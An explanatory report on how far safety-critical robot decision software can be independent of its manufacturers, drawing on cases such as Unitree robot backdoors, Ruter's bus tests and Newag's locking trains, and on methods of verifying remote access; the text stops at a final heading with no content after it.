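# Independence of safety-critical robot decision software from its manufacturers, and how to verify it

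## What does it mean for robot software to be independent of its makers?

A robot's decision software turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. For decades most industrial robots needed little of it because they repeated one path all day behind a fence. Newer robots work near people and handle objects that no programmer listed in advance. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous workplaces, illustrates the difference with vacuum cleaners. An automatic cleaner follows the same path every time, an adaptive one spends longer where the dirt is, and an autonomous one might put off cleaning altogether because someone in the house is asleep. Such autonomy is useful but hard to check because the designers cannot write down every action beforehand.

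Robot software can depend on a company in four ways. The company may have written the software, may be able to change it (often long after the sale), may supply another part that fails at the same time, or may control the people who evaluate it. People use "independence" to mean the absence of any of these ties, so software can be independent of a company in one respect and completely dependent on it in another.

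### One command, from camera to motor

Suppose a humanoid robot in a warehouse is ordered to move a grey tote (a plastic storage bin) from a cart to a conveyor. The body maker built and sold the robot, and the model maker trained the program that computes its movements. A checker supplier provides a separate safety device, and the operator runs the warehouse.

| Part | Its job when the order arrives | Supplier in the example |
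|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns camera images and joint readings into the positions of the tote, the conveyor and any people | Body maker |
| Learned model | Computes how the arms and hands should move next | Model maker |
| Motion controller | Works out the force each joint needs and keeps the robot upright | Body maker |
| Safety function | Blocks or replaces the command if a person is too near | Checker supplier |
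| Motor drive | Feeds current to the motors | Body maker, often through a component firm |

The example is invented, but it closely resembles the setup at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. The humanoid Digit lifts totes from mobile robots onto conveyors there, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility Robotics makes Digit's body and also supplies Arc, the software that coordinates each handoff. GXO gets the robot and software together under a "robots-as-a-service" agreement.

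To make a learned model that can grasp a tote, engineers adjust a very large set of numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a large set of examples. They do not write rules for grasping, and nobody can read the numbers the way an engineer reads a rule. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) distinguishes two jobs such a model can do. A planning model produces sub-goals ("grasp the tote by its rim") that other software carries out. A control model directly outputs motor commands, joint velocities or forces, which gives its maker far more say over what the limbs do.

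One company can already build a robot while another supplies the software that controls it. The Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in which Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the line needed. One Google DeepMind model tracked the task while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the trial is a proof of concept, and the companies did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line.

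The border between model and motion controller is not fixed either. In July 2026, Google DeepMind extended its models to control the whole body, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The system can also drive a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or separate ways to move (The Robot Report, 2026, *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control*). As a bought-in model takes over more of the body, the body maker's own code decides less of what the robot does.

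A safety function is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Stopping when a person comes too near is a safety function, unlike finding the right tote. A safety function brings the robot into a safe state, a condition that removes or reduces the danger. For an arm bolted to the floor, a standstill with the power off is usually a safe state. With an emergency stop, a person halts the machine by pressing a button, which helps only if somebody sees the danger in time.

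A sudden loss of power is not a safe state for a walking robot, because the robot falls over. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned this. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard, because the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. The next version carried an onboard safety PLC (programmable logic controller, a small dedicated industrial computer) that steps in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad choice. It also had a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before the power goes off. Agility still kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers. The newest model, Digit 5, can stop or sit down when a person is close, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely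 Alongside People* (2026) reports, so sitting is a safe state for this robot.

IEC 61508, the main standard for functional safety (safety that depends on a control system doing its job), grades the reliability of safety functions from level 1 to level 4. At level 3, a function in constant use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. The success rate on the Mercedes-Benz lines was 96%. The two figures measure different things, since a dropped bracket need not hurt anyone, but the gap between them explains why engineers do not want to rely on a learned model alone to protect people from a motor. The 2021 white paper recommends never connecting a machine-learning component directly to the motors, and having a "more analysable 'governor'" check its output first. Such a governor is a checker, a separate and usually simpler program or device that can block, alter or replace unsafe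 commands.

Checkers can also come from outside the manufacturer. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility has brought in a specialist supplier, FORT Robotics. Among other things, FORT supplies a pendant that lets a human manager halt a robot at once, and systems that help Agility's robot Digit detect people its own sensors would miss.

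*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers: physical parts, operating system and communication software, decision algorithms, and, at the top, cloud services and data. The top layer matters here, although the tote order need not pass through it, because it includes over-the-air updates, which are software changes sent to a machine through a network. A company that supplies none of the parts in the table but controls the update channel could replace the software in most of them overnight.

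### Four kinds of independence

The definitions below all need a named company to make sense. "Independent software" is an unfinished phrase until someone adds "of whom".

- Independence of authorship: an organisation other than the maker in question wrote the software.
- Operational independence: after handover, the maker cannot change, command or stop the software without the operator's consent.
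- Failure independence: one component's failure does not make another's failure more likely. In symbols, if A and B are the events that two components fail, P(B given A) is no greater than P(B).
- Independence of assessment: the maker neither controls nor influences those who judge the software.

Each kind of independence can exist without the other three. Suppose the model maker trains the model and hands it to the body maker. The body maker's staff then install new versions over the network whenever they like, run the model on the same computer as the safety function, and approve the result themselves. In this case, the model is independent of the body maker only in authorship.

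Suppose the maker of the robot's body also writes every program and approves its own work, and all the programs run on one computer. If the robot is cut off from every network and only the operator can change anything, the software has operational independence but no other kind.

The body maker could achieve failure independence by putting its own stopping program on a second computer with separate power and sensors. The stopping program would still work if the main computer crashed, even though one company wrote both programs, can alter both and has judged both. Chip designers build for this separation. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computing module, which will run human detection in Digit 5, has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI.

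It is easy to find robots that have been independently assessed but whose software is not independent of the maker in other ways. In November 2025, according to *The Latest From Agility*, Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robot had passed a safety field inspection recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, at a customer's fulfilment site. Such an inspection can be sound, but it doesn't change who writes the software or who controls its updates.

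These distinctions help clarify vague claims of independence. Koetsier, for example, calls FORT's product a "trusted, independent safety architecture". It is independent of Agility in authorship, and it may also be independent in failure if it shares no sensor, power supply or radio link with the robot's own safety system. But readers can't tell from the phrase who can update the pendant's software or who has judged it.

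### Four hard cases

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and change. Suppose the body maker takes a public program, builds it and sends it to the warehouse robots over the air. Outsiders wrote most of the code, so its authorship is largely independent, but the body maker still controls its operation. It picks the version, may add private changes, and can replace the whole program at any time. An inspector can learn from the public code what the project released, but can't know whether a robot is running that code unless the operator has some way to compare the two. Open code makes independent assessment easier, but someone still has to do the assessment.

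In the next case, the model maker updates its model directly every night, and the body maker has no access to it. The body maker can truthfully say that it neither wrote nor controls the program moving the arms. But the operator gains little, because another company can change the robot's behaviour overnight. The updates also undermine outside inspection, however independent the inspector is, because the version examined on Monday has been replaced by Tuesday.

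In the reverse case, the body maker writes all the software in-house, freezes it at delivery and gives the operator the update key. This key is a secret number used to sign software. The robot installs a file only if it carries a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. The software has no independence of authorship, but its operational independence can still be complete if nobody can access it or change its behaviour without the key. A forgotten diagnostic port or a backdoor (a hidden way to gain access to a system or change its behaviour) would undo that independence. The operator can refuse a bad update, but if it finds a fault it must still ask the body maker to write the repair, because it lacks the skill to do so itself.

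Last, suppose two firms with no ties to each other each supply a checker, and both checkers read the same camera. Each checker misses a person once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses were independent, both would fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, encounters. But if a dirty lens causes one tenth of each checker's misses, or one in 10,000 encounters, both fail together at least that often. Other causes add less than one joint failure in a million encounters. Sharing the camera therefore makes joint failures about a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the misses were independent, and adding checkers from a third or fourth firm that use the same camera would hardly help.

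NVIDIA's design for safety through external cameras includes a program that monitors for blocked cameras, lost connections and conditions unlike those in the training data, such as failing lights. When it detects one, the system stops relying on the external cameras and reactivates the robot's onboard safety functions. This increases failure independence, as long as the program detects the fault and the onboard functions use other sensors. In NVIDIA's trailer-loading example, however, the external system switches off a forklift's onboard safety system while no worker is in the loading area, so that the forklift can work at full speed. An error in the external system at that moment can disable the protection meant to back it up.

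### The arguments for and against

Makers have commercial reasons to want fewer stops and fewer barriers. Claims Journal reports that Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told reporters that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs plexiglass walls around it. He is surely right, but Agility has a conflict of interest because it profits from removing the walls and also builds the software that has to replace them. Nothing suggests that Agility has cut corners, and it has brought in outside suppliers and inspectors. Still, every maker of robot bodies has this conflict, and customers cannot see how a company resolves it.

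A maker's access to robots it has sold is a separate worry. A company that can send a good update can also send a harmful one, and so can a thief with its passwords or a government with power over it. Makers have kept and used such access to machines they had already sold. Governments have started to act on this worry. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, and that China builds many of the bodies on which Google's software might run. Using a model bought from another company would not settle that concern, because any access hidden in a motion controller or a radio module would remain.

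A maker can also go out of business. Agility earned about $1.8 million in 2025 and posted an operating loss of $140 million. It also reported about $300 million in multiyear orders, and its stock market listing in November 2026 raised roughly $465 million before expenses, enough to cover a little over three years of losses at the 2025 rate. An industrial robot can last much longer than that. If a body maker fails, an operator that depends on its servers, fleet software or signature on each update may be left with working machines that nobody can repair.

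Learned models also make mistakes. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has asked how a robot will respond when its "AI brain" orders something wrong, as quoted in Technology Magazine's *New NVIDIA Halos Tech Secures Agility Humanoid Robots*. Kube and colleagues scored 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, with a language model making most of the judgements and human experts validating the method. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. Models have improved since, but nobody has shown that any of them can go unchecked.

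However, an outside supplier may lack the body maker's knowledge of its own machine. Agility's falling robot is the best example. A stop signal that would suit almost any wheeled machine was dangerous for this one, and an outside supplier with a generic stop device could easily repeat the error. Feng and colleagues also point out that faults rarely stay in the layer where they begin. When four companies each own a layer, a fault that starts in one and causes harm in another may be no company's responsibility.

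Liability is another argument against independence. A body maker that is liable for injuries has good reason to refuse code it cannot inspect or correct, and an injured worker may be worse off if four suppliers can each blame the others.

The strongest objection is probably that requiring operators' consent slows down repairs. Agility argues that a maker must keep monitoring its AI after deployment to catch underperformance, unanticipated conditions, and model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world departs from the training data. If a fault appears in one warehouse, a maker with network access can repair every robot of that type within hours. If each operator must agree first, the robots will run the faulty version for longer, and some operators will never get round to agreeing.

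There is less real disagreement here than there seems to be, once each argument is matched with the kind of independence it supports. Conflicts of interest are a reason for independent assessment. Hidden access and the risk of insolvency are reasons for operational independence, and the risk of insolvency also means that somebody else must be able to obtain the source code and the tools to maintain it. Model errors are a reason for failure independence. None of these arguments strictly requires a different author, though people often picture one when they hear "independent software". The objections about knowledge and liability apply mostly to outside authorship. A body maker can still build a separate safety computer and let outsiders judge it, although the outsiders will need the maker's documents and some of its expertise.

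The two sides conflict most directly over updates. Requiring the operator's consent keeps known faults in service longer, but without that requirement the maker can change a robot after it has passed its tests. One compromise would let the maker impose restrictions immediately, such as a lower speed, and require consent for everything else. But restrictions can also do harm. A badly timed stop can drop a load or topple a legged robot, and a maker in a payment dispute could use the same power to shut down a warehouse.

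### Software always has some maker

Removing one company from a robot means bringing in another or giving more work to one already there. Suppliers that look separate can also rely on the same third company, as with Agility's robot Digit. Agility turned to FORT for an outside safety layer. FORT Robotics (2026) announced in June that it had built a safety application on NVIDIA's open-source design for external cameras, and Agility runs its onboard human detection on NVIDIA hardware. A customer who counts Agility and FORT as two separate protections should ask which NVIDIA components they share, because a flaw in a shared component could weaken both.

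NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection laboratory that checks whether customers have integrated its safety components correctly and issues a certificate. The customer takes that certificate to a separate certification agency, such as TÜV Rheinland, which makes the final decision. But NVIDIA presents it as an advantage that partners don't have to re-evaluate the platform from scratch, and it releases one of the documents on using the platform for safety only under a confidentiality agreement. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA is also building robot models. A company that sells no robots could therefore supply a robot's learned model and the computer that runs its checker, and also carry out the first inspection of how the parts fit together.

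New dependence can also arise after the purchase. In May the checker supplier, FORT Robotics (2026), announced that it had bought Mapless AI, which specialises in driving vehicles remotely and supervising automated ones. Remote supervision may well prevent accidents, but it requires a channel through which somebody outside the warehouse can intervene in what a machine does. An operator that chose an outside safety supplier to limit the body maker's influence would have to find out who controls that channel.

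An operator could try to avoid all this by writing its own decision software and running it on hardware it had inspected itself, but few have the staff. An operator that did so would become the maker, with the same commercial interest in fewer stops, and would still need someone else to look for its mistakes.

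## Can makers still control machines they have sold?

Some makers can still control machines they have sold. In 2025, two researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in a popular robot dog, and a Norwegian transport operator reported that a Chinese manufacturer could reach the power systems of its buses over the mobile network. Investigations like these are the best available evidence on operational independence, because an operator can't check what a maker says about its own access without opening the machine or recording what it transmits.

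An investigation may show capability (the maker, or somebody holding its keys, could get in), use (somebody did get in) or intent (the maker built the access for that purpose), and each needs its own evidence. Manufacturers often keep remote access for repairs, and in software a technician's login can look exactly like a saboteur's. Remote access that could stop a machine is therefore not evidence that anyone has used it to do so.

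### A hidden connection in a robot dog

The Go1, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, sells in the United States for less than $4,000. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the robot came with a program that opened a tunnel to an outside server once it detected an internet connection. Because a tunnel starts from inside the owner's network, it usually gets past a firewall that would block a connection from outside. The program used CloudSail, a commercial remote-management product from another Chinese firm, Zhexi Technology. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre came across the program while tinkering with their own Go1s.

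Anyone with the key to the tunnel service could access any connected robot, look through its cameras and control it remotely. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* adds that the live camera feeds needed no login, while full control depended on whether the owner had changed the factory password. Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's robots. The service's data showed that 1,919 devices had connected to it, two of which were still active. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some time.

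Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key of the third-party tunnel service, that it had shut the service down, and that its newer models ran a more secure version. It added that many robots on the market have such a service. Unitree disputed how the researchers got in but accepted that a single key gave access to customers' robots. The shutdown protected the owners, who had never known the connection was on, but it also showed that Unitree could switch it off for all of them.

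The researchers used the capability themselves, so it clearly exists, but nobody has shown that Unitree used it. The 1,919 connections are evidence only that robots enrolled in the service, not that anyone looked through their cameras. There is even less evidence about Unitree's intent. The researchers found remnants of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page. These would fit a paid remote-control service that Unitree started and abandoned, though the researchers wondered whether the page was only there as an excuse. Makris told Axios that the cause might have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the flaw an intentional breach of national security. The published findings don't show that the flaw was intentional, but concern that it was has since contributed to American restrictions on Chinese robots.

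Whether an access route was planned may matter less to an operator than it seems, because a thief can use one that a careless programmer left open just as easily.

### What a humanoid sent out

In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches examined the Unitree G1. Mayoral-Vilches first took the robot apart to see which computers it contained and how they connect, then copied its complete filesystem, read the programs without running them, studied the encryption that protects the configuration files, and recorded the robot's network connections while it was running. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and so has some commercial interest in finding robots insecure, but the paper describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat much of the work.

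The recordings showed that the G1 stayed connected to outside servers and sent them telemetry, which is data a machine reports about itself, without notifying the user or asking for consent. According to the study, the data included sound, images, spatial information and the state of the robot's motors. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) is more cautious, reporting that the stream went to servers in China and "could potentially include" audio, visual and spatial data. The difference matters because a program that can send sound may never have done so.

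Unlike the Go1 case, the G1 case includes evidence of use, but that evidence is only of data leaving the robot. A company can't move a robot's joints by receiving joint temperatures and camera frames. The update channel could change the robot's behaviour, but it isn't hidden, since Unitree advertises it as "Continuous OTA Software Upgrade and Update". The telemetry finding is therefore serious evidence about surveillance but only indirect evidence about control.

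On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a more direct threat to control, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models, including the G1, that let an attacker within radio range take over a robot completely. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. Unitree's assurance about its newer models had covered only the Go1 flaw. The researchers had first written to the company in May and, they say, heard nothing after July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes for security vulnerabilities and "network-related issues" and would send them out soon. It is unclear whether that wording covers the telemetry.

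Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners could meanwhile keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off, but added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." If he is right, owners of these robots can get operational independence only by hacking them.

Researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they can afford them, so the published findings don't show that Unitree is unusually bad. A humanoid that its maker leases to a few warehouses is much harder to obtain and examine, so a lack of published findings about it is only weak evidence that it is any better.

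### Two buses inside a mountain

Investigators have studied vehicles more thoroughly, and the results apply fairly well to robots. Like a robot, an electric bus has motors, a battery, several computers and a mobile data link to its manufacturer. Bus operators employ mechanics and answer to the public, so they have the means and a reason to inspect these systems. Robots are the harder case because a bus driver can still steer and brake if the software goes wrong, whereas a robot depends on its software to control its movements.

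Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, has more than 100 buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. In 2025 it tested a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain. The rock blocked outside signals, which made it much easier to tell what each bus was trying to send and what it would accept.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. The Yutong bus could, and its manufacturer had direct digital access to each vehicle for updates and diagnostics. The mobile link used a Romanian SIM card and reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not transmit pictures. Experts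 also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong, which the platform's provider has fixed. As with CloudSail and the Go1, remote access depended partly on a supplier that the operator had never chosen.

In its statement, Ruter describes a connection and infers what it would allow, but doesn't report that anyone stopped a bus remotely. Later accounts made stronger claims. Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) opens by reporting that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off. The test also didn't compare Chinese with European engineering, since one bus was three years older than the other. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that newer vehicles generally have over-the-air updates, including the Mercedes eIntouro.

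Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It told the *Berliner Zeitung* newspaper that no physical connection links the bus's communication unit to steering, propulsion or braking. It also said updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. The account of the Danish transport company Movia also seemed to contradict Ruter's. Movia said advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had presented the findings at a conference, and that these showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus.

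Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Ruter says nobody can drive the buses remotely. Its claim is about cutting the power, which would stop a bus without touching the steering or brakes. The Danish account is compatible with that if "take control" means driving. Two conflicts remain. Yutong says there is no link to propulsion, while Ruter says there is a link to the power supply that propulsion depends on. Yutong also says the operator approves each update, while Ruter describes direct access by the manufacturer. An engineer with a wiring diagram and a bus could probably settle the first conflict in a day. The second depends on who can send an update without the approval step, which can't be determined from the approval screen.

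Like Ruter, a British inquiry concluded in January 2026 that remote disabling was technically possible, but it found no evidence of such sabotage, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026). Britain continued to buy and run the buses. That seems a defensible response to a capability that is not known to have been used, as long as somebody also reduces the capability.

The Yutong bus is easy to isolate because it has only one route between the outside world and its critical functions. Ruter is developing firewalls to keep control local, and is delaying incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus. It is also tightening the security requirements for future purchases. Singapore's transport authority relies on a simpler barrier. The acting transport minister says that only authorised staff on site can update a public bus, and that they need a physical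 cable to do it.

These measures give the operator considerable operational independence without anyone rewriting the maker's software, but holding back an update helps only if somebody can tell what is in it. Ruter also warns that the measures will become harder to apply as buses gain driver support and autonomy, because their systems will be more tightly integrated. Many robots are probably that tightly integrated already. An operator can cut a bus's mobile link and lose little more than remote diagnostics, but a robot that gets its tasks or part of its perception from a cloud service may stop being useful if disconnected.

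### Trains that would not start

A machine can also stop under conditions set by its maker, without any outside connection. In 2017, the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in Lower Silesia. Four years later, the railway invited bids for a major overhaul. Newag bid but lost to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS).

The trains that SPS overhauled would not start. According to RAILTARGET, when the workshop coupled a working train to one of them to tow it away, the working train stopped too. Newag attributed the stoppage to a "safety system", which 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention. SPS faced contractual penalties for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security experts.

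Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' onboard controllers and decompiled it, turning the machine's instructions back into something a person can read. The group then used an algorithm to compare the code of working trains with that of stopped ones, according to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right to Repair Nightmare*. Trains of one type should have nearly identical software, so starting with the differences between working and stopped trains leaves much less code to read.

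The group concluded that somebody had deliberately programmed the trains to lock. *Newag admits*, Woźniak's article for the Polish outlet OKO.press, describes several triggers. One was standing still for more than 21 days. Others depended on whether satellite positioning placed the train in certain areas, including the yards of independent workshops. Train 31WE-015, which an independent yard had been due to service in November 2021, locked itself on 21 November and unlocked on 1 December, then locked again from 21 December to 1 January. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the group's analysis trustworthy.

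Dragon Sector unlocked the trains by changing settings stored in memory rather than the program, because a changed program would have needed new certification before the trains could legally run. It therefore did not fix 31WE-015, whose lock depended on the date rather than a stored setting. According to Railway Technology, Dragon Sector also said that nobody can update the software on these trains remotely. If its analysis is right, disconnecting a machine from every network doesn't guarantee operational independence, because the maker can program it before delivery to stop on a certain date or at a certain place.

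Newag denies all of this in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025), stating that it has never built in anything to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It says that maintenance is only about 5% of its business, and that every fault damages the reputation for reliability it relies on to sell new trains. It also says that SPS took on work without the necessary software, licences or skills, and then paid hackers to break in.

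The argument about motive has some force, but it doesn't explain the code. Newag at first suggested that competitors had tampered with the software, but it states in its lawsuit that Dragon Sector's work did not involve installing modified software. Woźniak treats this as an admission that the hackers could not have written the locks. It does clear them, but somebody else could still have tampered with the software. Outside tampering is harder to reconcile with the driver's display, which runs on a separate system and could show a copyright warning, apparently when a train moved after more than 21 days at a standstill. An outsider would have had to plant the same threshold in both systems, on trains belonging to several railways. Tampering by a repairer therefore looks unlikely, but this doesn't establish who wrote the locks, at Newag or elsewhere, or on whose orders.

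The courts have not yet decided the dispute over Newag's trains, as far as the public record shows. Prokurator Krajowy (2024), a letter from Poland's National Prosecutor to the speaker of parliament, confirms a criminal investigation in Kraków into whether someone misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. Newag also sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for alleged defamation and copyright infringement, according to *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024). Proceedings opened on 28 August 2024. Newag sought almost six million złotys, about €1.4 million, and asked for a closed trial, but the judge refused to close it. The note on court cases in Newag's 2025 accounts (Newag, 2026), signed on 24 April 2026, covers only land disputes and gives no outcome for the software suit.

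### What each method can find

These investigators used four main methods, and each has its own blind spots.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Which routes lead into the machine, and what stops working without them | Built-in locks, and triggers that the test site happens to block | Ruter's buses |
| Traffic capture | When the machine connects, to which servers, and how much it sends | The content of encrypted messages, and channels that stay silent during the recording | Unitree G1 |
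| Firmware analysis (reading the software stored in the machine) | Dormant functions and the conditions that activate them | Programs on the maker's servers, chips that nobody copied, and whether a function ever ran | Unitree G1, Newag trains |
| Comparison of units | What separates a working machine from a stopped one | Anything that every unit contains | Newag trains |

The choice of test matters because a test that exposes a problem in one machine can miss a different problem in another. If Ruter's engineers had taken an Impuls train into their mountain, they would have correctly found no remote update channel, and the result would have reassured them. The rock would also have blocked the satellite signal, so the test could not have triggered a lock that depended on position. Comparing two Go1 robots would have revealed nothing suspicious, because both came with the tunnel program.

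Traffic capture is the easiest of the four to repeat, and an operator can leave it running for months. But it is a weak test of control because it records only the commands a maker sends, not the ones it could send. A month without commands may mean that the maker has no access, or that it had no reason to use it. Firmware analysis can distinguish these cases, but it takes rare skills, and the results apply only to the copied version. It also works much better on explicit rules, such as an instruction to stop on a certain date, than on a learned model.

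None of the methods is good at establishing afterwards whether anyone used remote access. An investigator needs logs for that, and the maker or its cloud supplier usually keeps them. The count of 1,919 Go1 connections came from the tunnel service's own data, which the researchers could read only because the service was so badly protected. A maker with better security could have the same access without outsiders being able to count the connections. Operators who want evidence of use will need their own record of every remote session, kept on equipment that the maker can't alter.

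A positive finding also deserves more trust than a negative one. Finding a working tunnel proves that one exists, while a clean result means only that the testers didn't find one with the tools and time they had. Combining methods helps. An operator could record traffic for some weeks, have a specialist read the software for dormant functions, and then run the machine in isolation with false dates and positions to see whether it locks. These checks would still leave gaps, but they would have had a fair chance of finding the Newag locks, which depended on date, place and standing time, before the trains went in for service.

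### The right to open the software

Firmware analysis and comparison usually involve copying and decompiling someone else's program, which normally requires the copyright holder's permission. The most important exception in the European Union comes from the Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in Top System (case C-13/20). The Court held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile all or part of it to correct errors that affect its operation, including by disabling a function that prevents the application from working properly. The purchaser doesn't need a separate licence, but may decompile only as far as the correction requires. A contract can regulate how the purchaser exercises this right, but can't rule out error correction entirely.

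Newag contests nearly every element of the case for decompiling its software, even though a function that stops a train in a competitor's yard looks like a textbook example of when decompiling should be allowed. It argues that the railway, SPS and the hackers were not lawful holders of the control software, because the railway bought trains and never bought a licence for that program. It also argues that there was no error and no repair. Dragon Sector changed a stored value, not the program, so in Newag's view decompiling was unnecessary. Woźniak answers that nobody could have known which value to change without first understanding the program. That reply seems right, because whether a step was necessary has to depend on what the repairer knew beforehand. The licence argument is more dangerous for robot owners. If a court accepted that buying a machine doesn't make someone a lawful purchaser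 of its software, the earlier ruling on decompiling would be of little use to machine owners.

The ruling has other limits for robots. It gives the right only to purchasers, and a warehouse that rents robots as a service may not be one. It also covers only the correction of errors, so an operator whose robot works perfectly, and who only wants to check for a hidden stop function, would have a weaker case. The ruling is therefore most useful after a machine has failed, whereas a safety inspector would want to examine the software before then.

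Newag also has a serious safety argument. Railway control software falls under a dedicated standard, EN 50128, and an outsider who alters the software may disable a protection without noticing. The company recommended that train owners verify the integrity of their control systems once and then seal the key service connectors. Seals would help by making tampering visible, but an independent inspector may need the same connectors as a tamperer, so it matters who is allowed to break the seals.

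Despite their lawsuit, the two sides propose similar practical remedies. Woźniak wants public bodies to insist on source code, full documentation and a licence that lets third parties modify the software. Newag says that a railway that wants outside maintenance must secure the documentation, the software and a licence it can pass on to its workshop, and that Poland's rail regulator has repeatedly told railways to settle this in their purchase contracts. A robot buyer could ask for the same terms, plus explicit permission to inspect the software even when nothing is wrong. The buyer is most likely to get these terms before signing the order.

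## Can the decision software come from another company?

An operator that has the source code and a suitable licence can hire someone else to repair the manufacturer's decision software. Replacing it with another company's software is harder, because the new program needs a way to read the robot's sensors and send it commands. In February 2026, two uncrewed American combat aircraft flew with decision software from outside suppliers, while the manufacturers' software still handled the basic flying. Civilian robots and insulin pumps have a similar division, in which another company's software can make the higher-level decisions but the manufacturer usually keeps the layer nearest the motors.

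### What an outside program needs from the robot

Suppose the warehouse in the tote example wants to buy its learned model from a new supplier. The new model can exchange data and commands with the robot's body only through an interface, an agreed set of messages between programs. These messages have to cover at least five things.

The model needs sensor data stamped with the time of measurement. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 32 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so a picture that old shows the person in the wrong place. The model can correct for the delay using the time the camera took the picture, but the arrival time alone is not enough.

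The decision software also needs a list of the commands it may send, with their limits. *Core Messages*, a message set for uncrewed vehicles by LSTS, an underwater-robotics laboratory in Porto, includes a message for a vehicle's operational limits. For an aircraft, the limits should describe the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can safely fly. A robot arm's limits would cover speed, force and reach, and would have to change when the hand picked up something heavy.

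The body sends fault reports to the model. Without a report that a wrist motor is overheating, the model will keep commanding the wrist to lift. In the LSTS set, a component can report whether it is active and include a human-readable error message.

The stop channel should be separate from ordinary commands, so that a crashed model can't block it. It may also need to carry more than one kind of stop. The early Digit's falls showed that a stop has to put the robot in a state that the body's maker has found to be safe for that body.

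Finally, there must be a rule for which commands the robot follows when two programs send them at once. Embention's *CAN Protocol*, part of the documentation for an autopilot system, describes one solution, in which a device called an arbiter selects one of three built-in autopilots or an external one. The arbiter's status message shows which autopilot is selected and whether each of the four is "alive" and "ready", so an outside program can find out whether it is controlling the aircraft. But whoever programs the arbiter, often the body maker, decides when the outside program loses control.

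### Open interfaces and open code

Companies call many things "open". A published interface is a company's own description of how to send commands to its product, and the company can change or withdraw it with the next update. An open standard is a specification that any firm may follow and no single supplier controls. Open-source code is the program itself rather than a description of how to connect to it.

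A closed program can follow an open standard. Open Mission Systems, for example, is a standard for connecting the software and equipment on military aircraft. The *OAM Brochure* from AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, explains that the standard defines the interfaces and how data crosses them, but is "not an implementation specification". Two firms can therefore comply with it using completely different programs, and an inspector can't learn how either program works internally from the standard alone.

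The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the interface on the two combat aircraft, is also separate from the programs that use it. The US government owns the interface, and the Air Force made it public in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). The suppliers own their programs and license them to the Air Force. Shield AI (2026), which sells one of the programs, says it also had a part in the interface's design, describing itself as "at the forefront of shaping and implementing this architecture".

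### Combat aircraft with software sold separately

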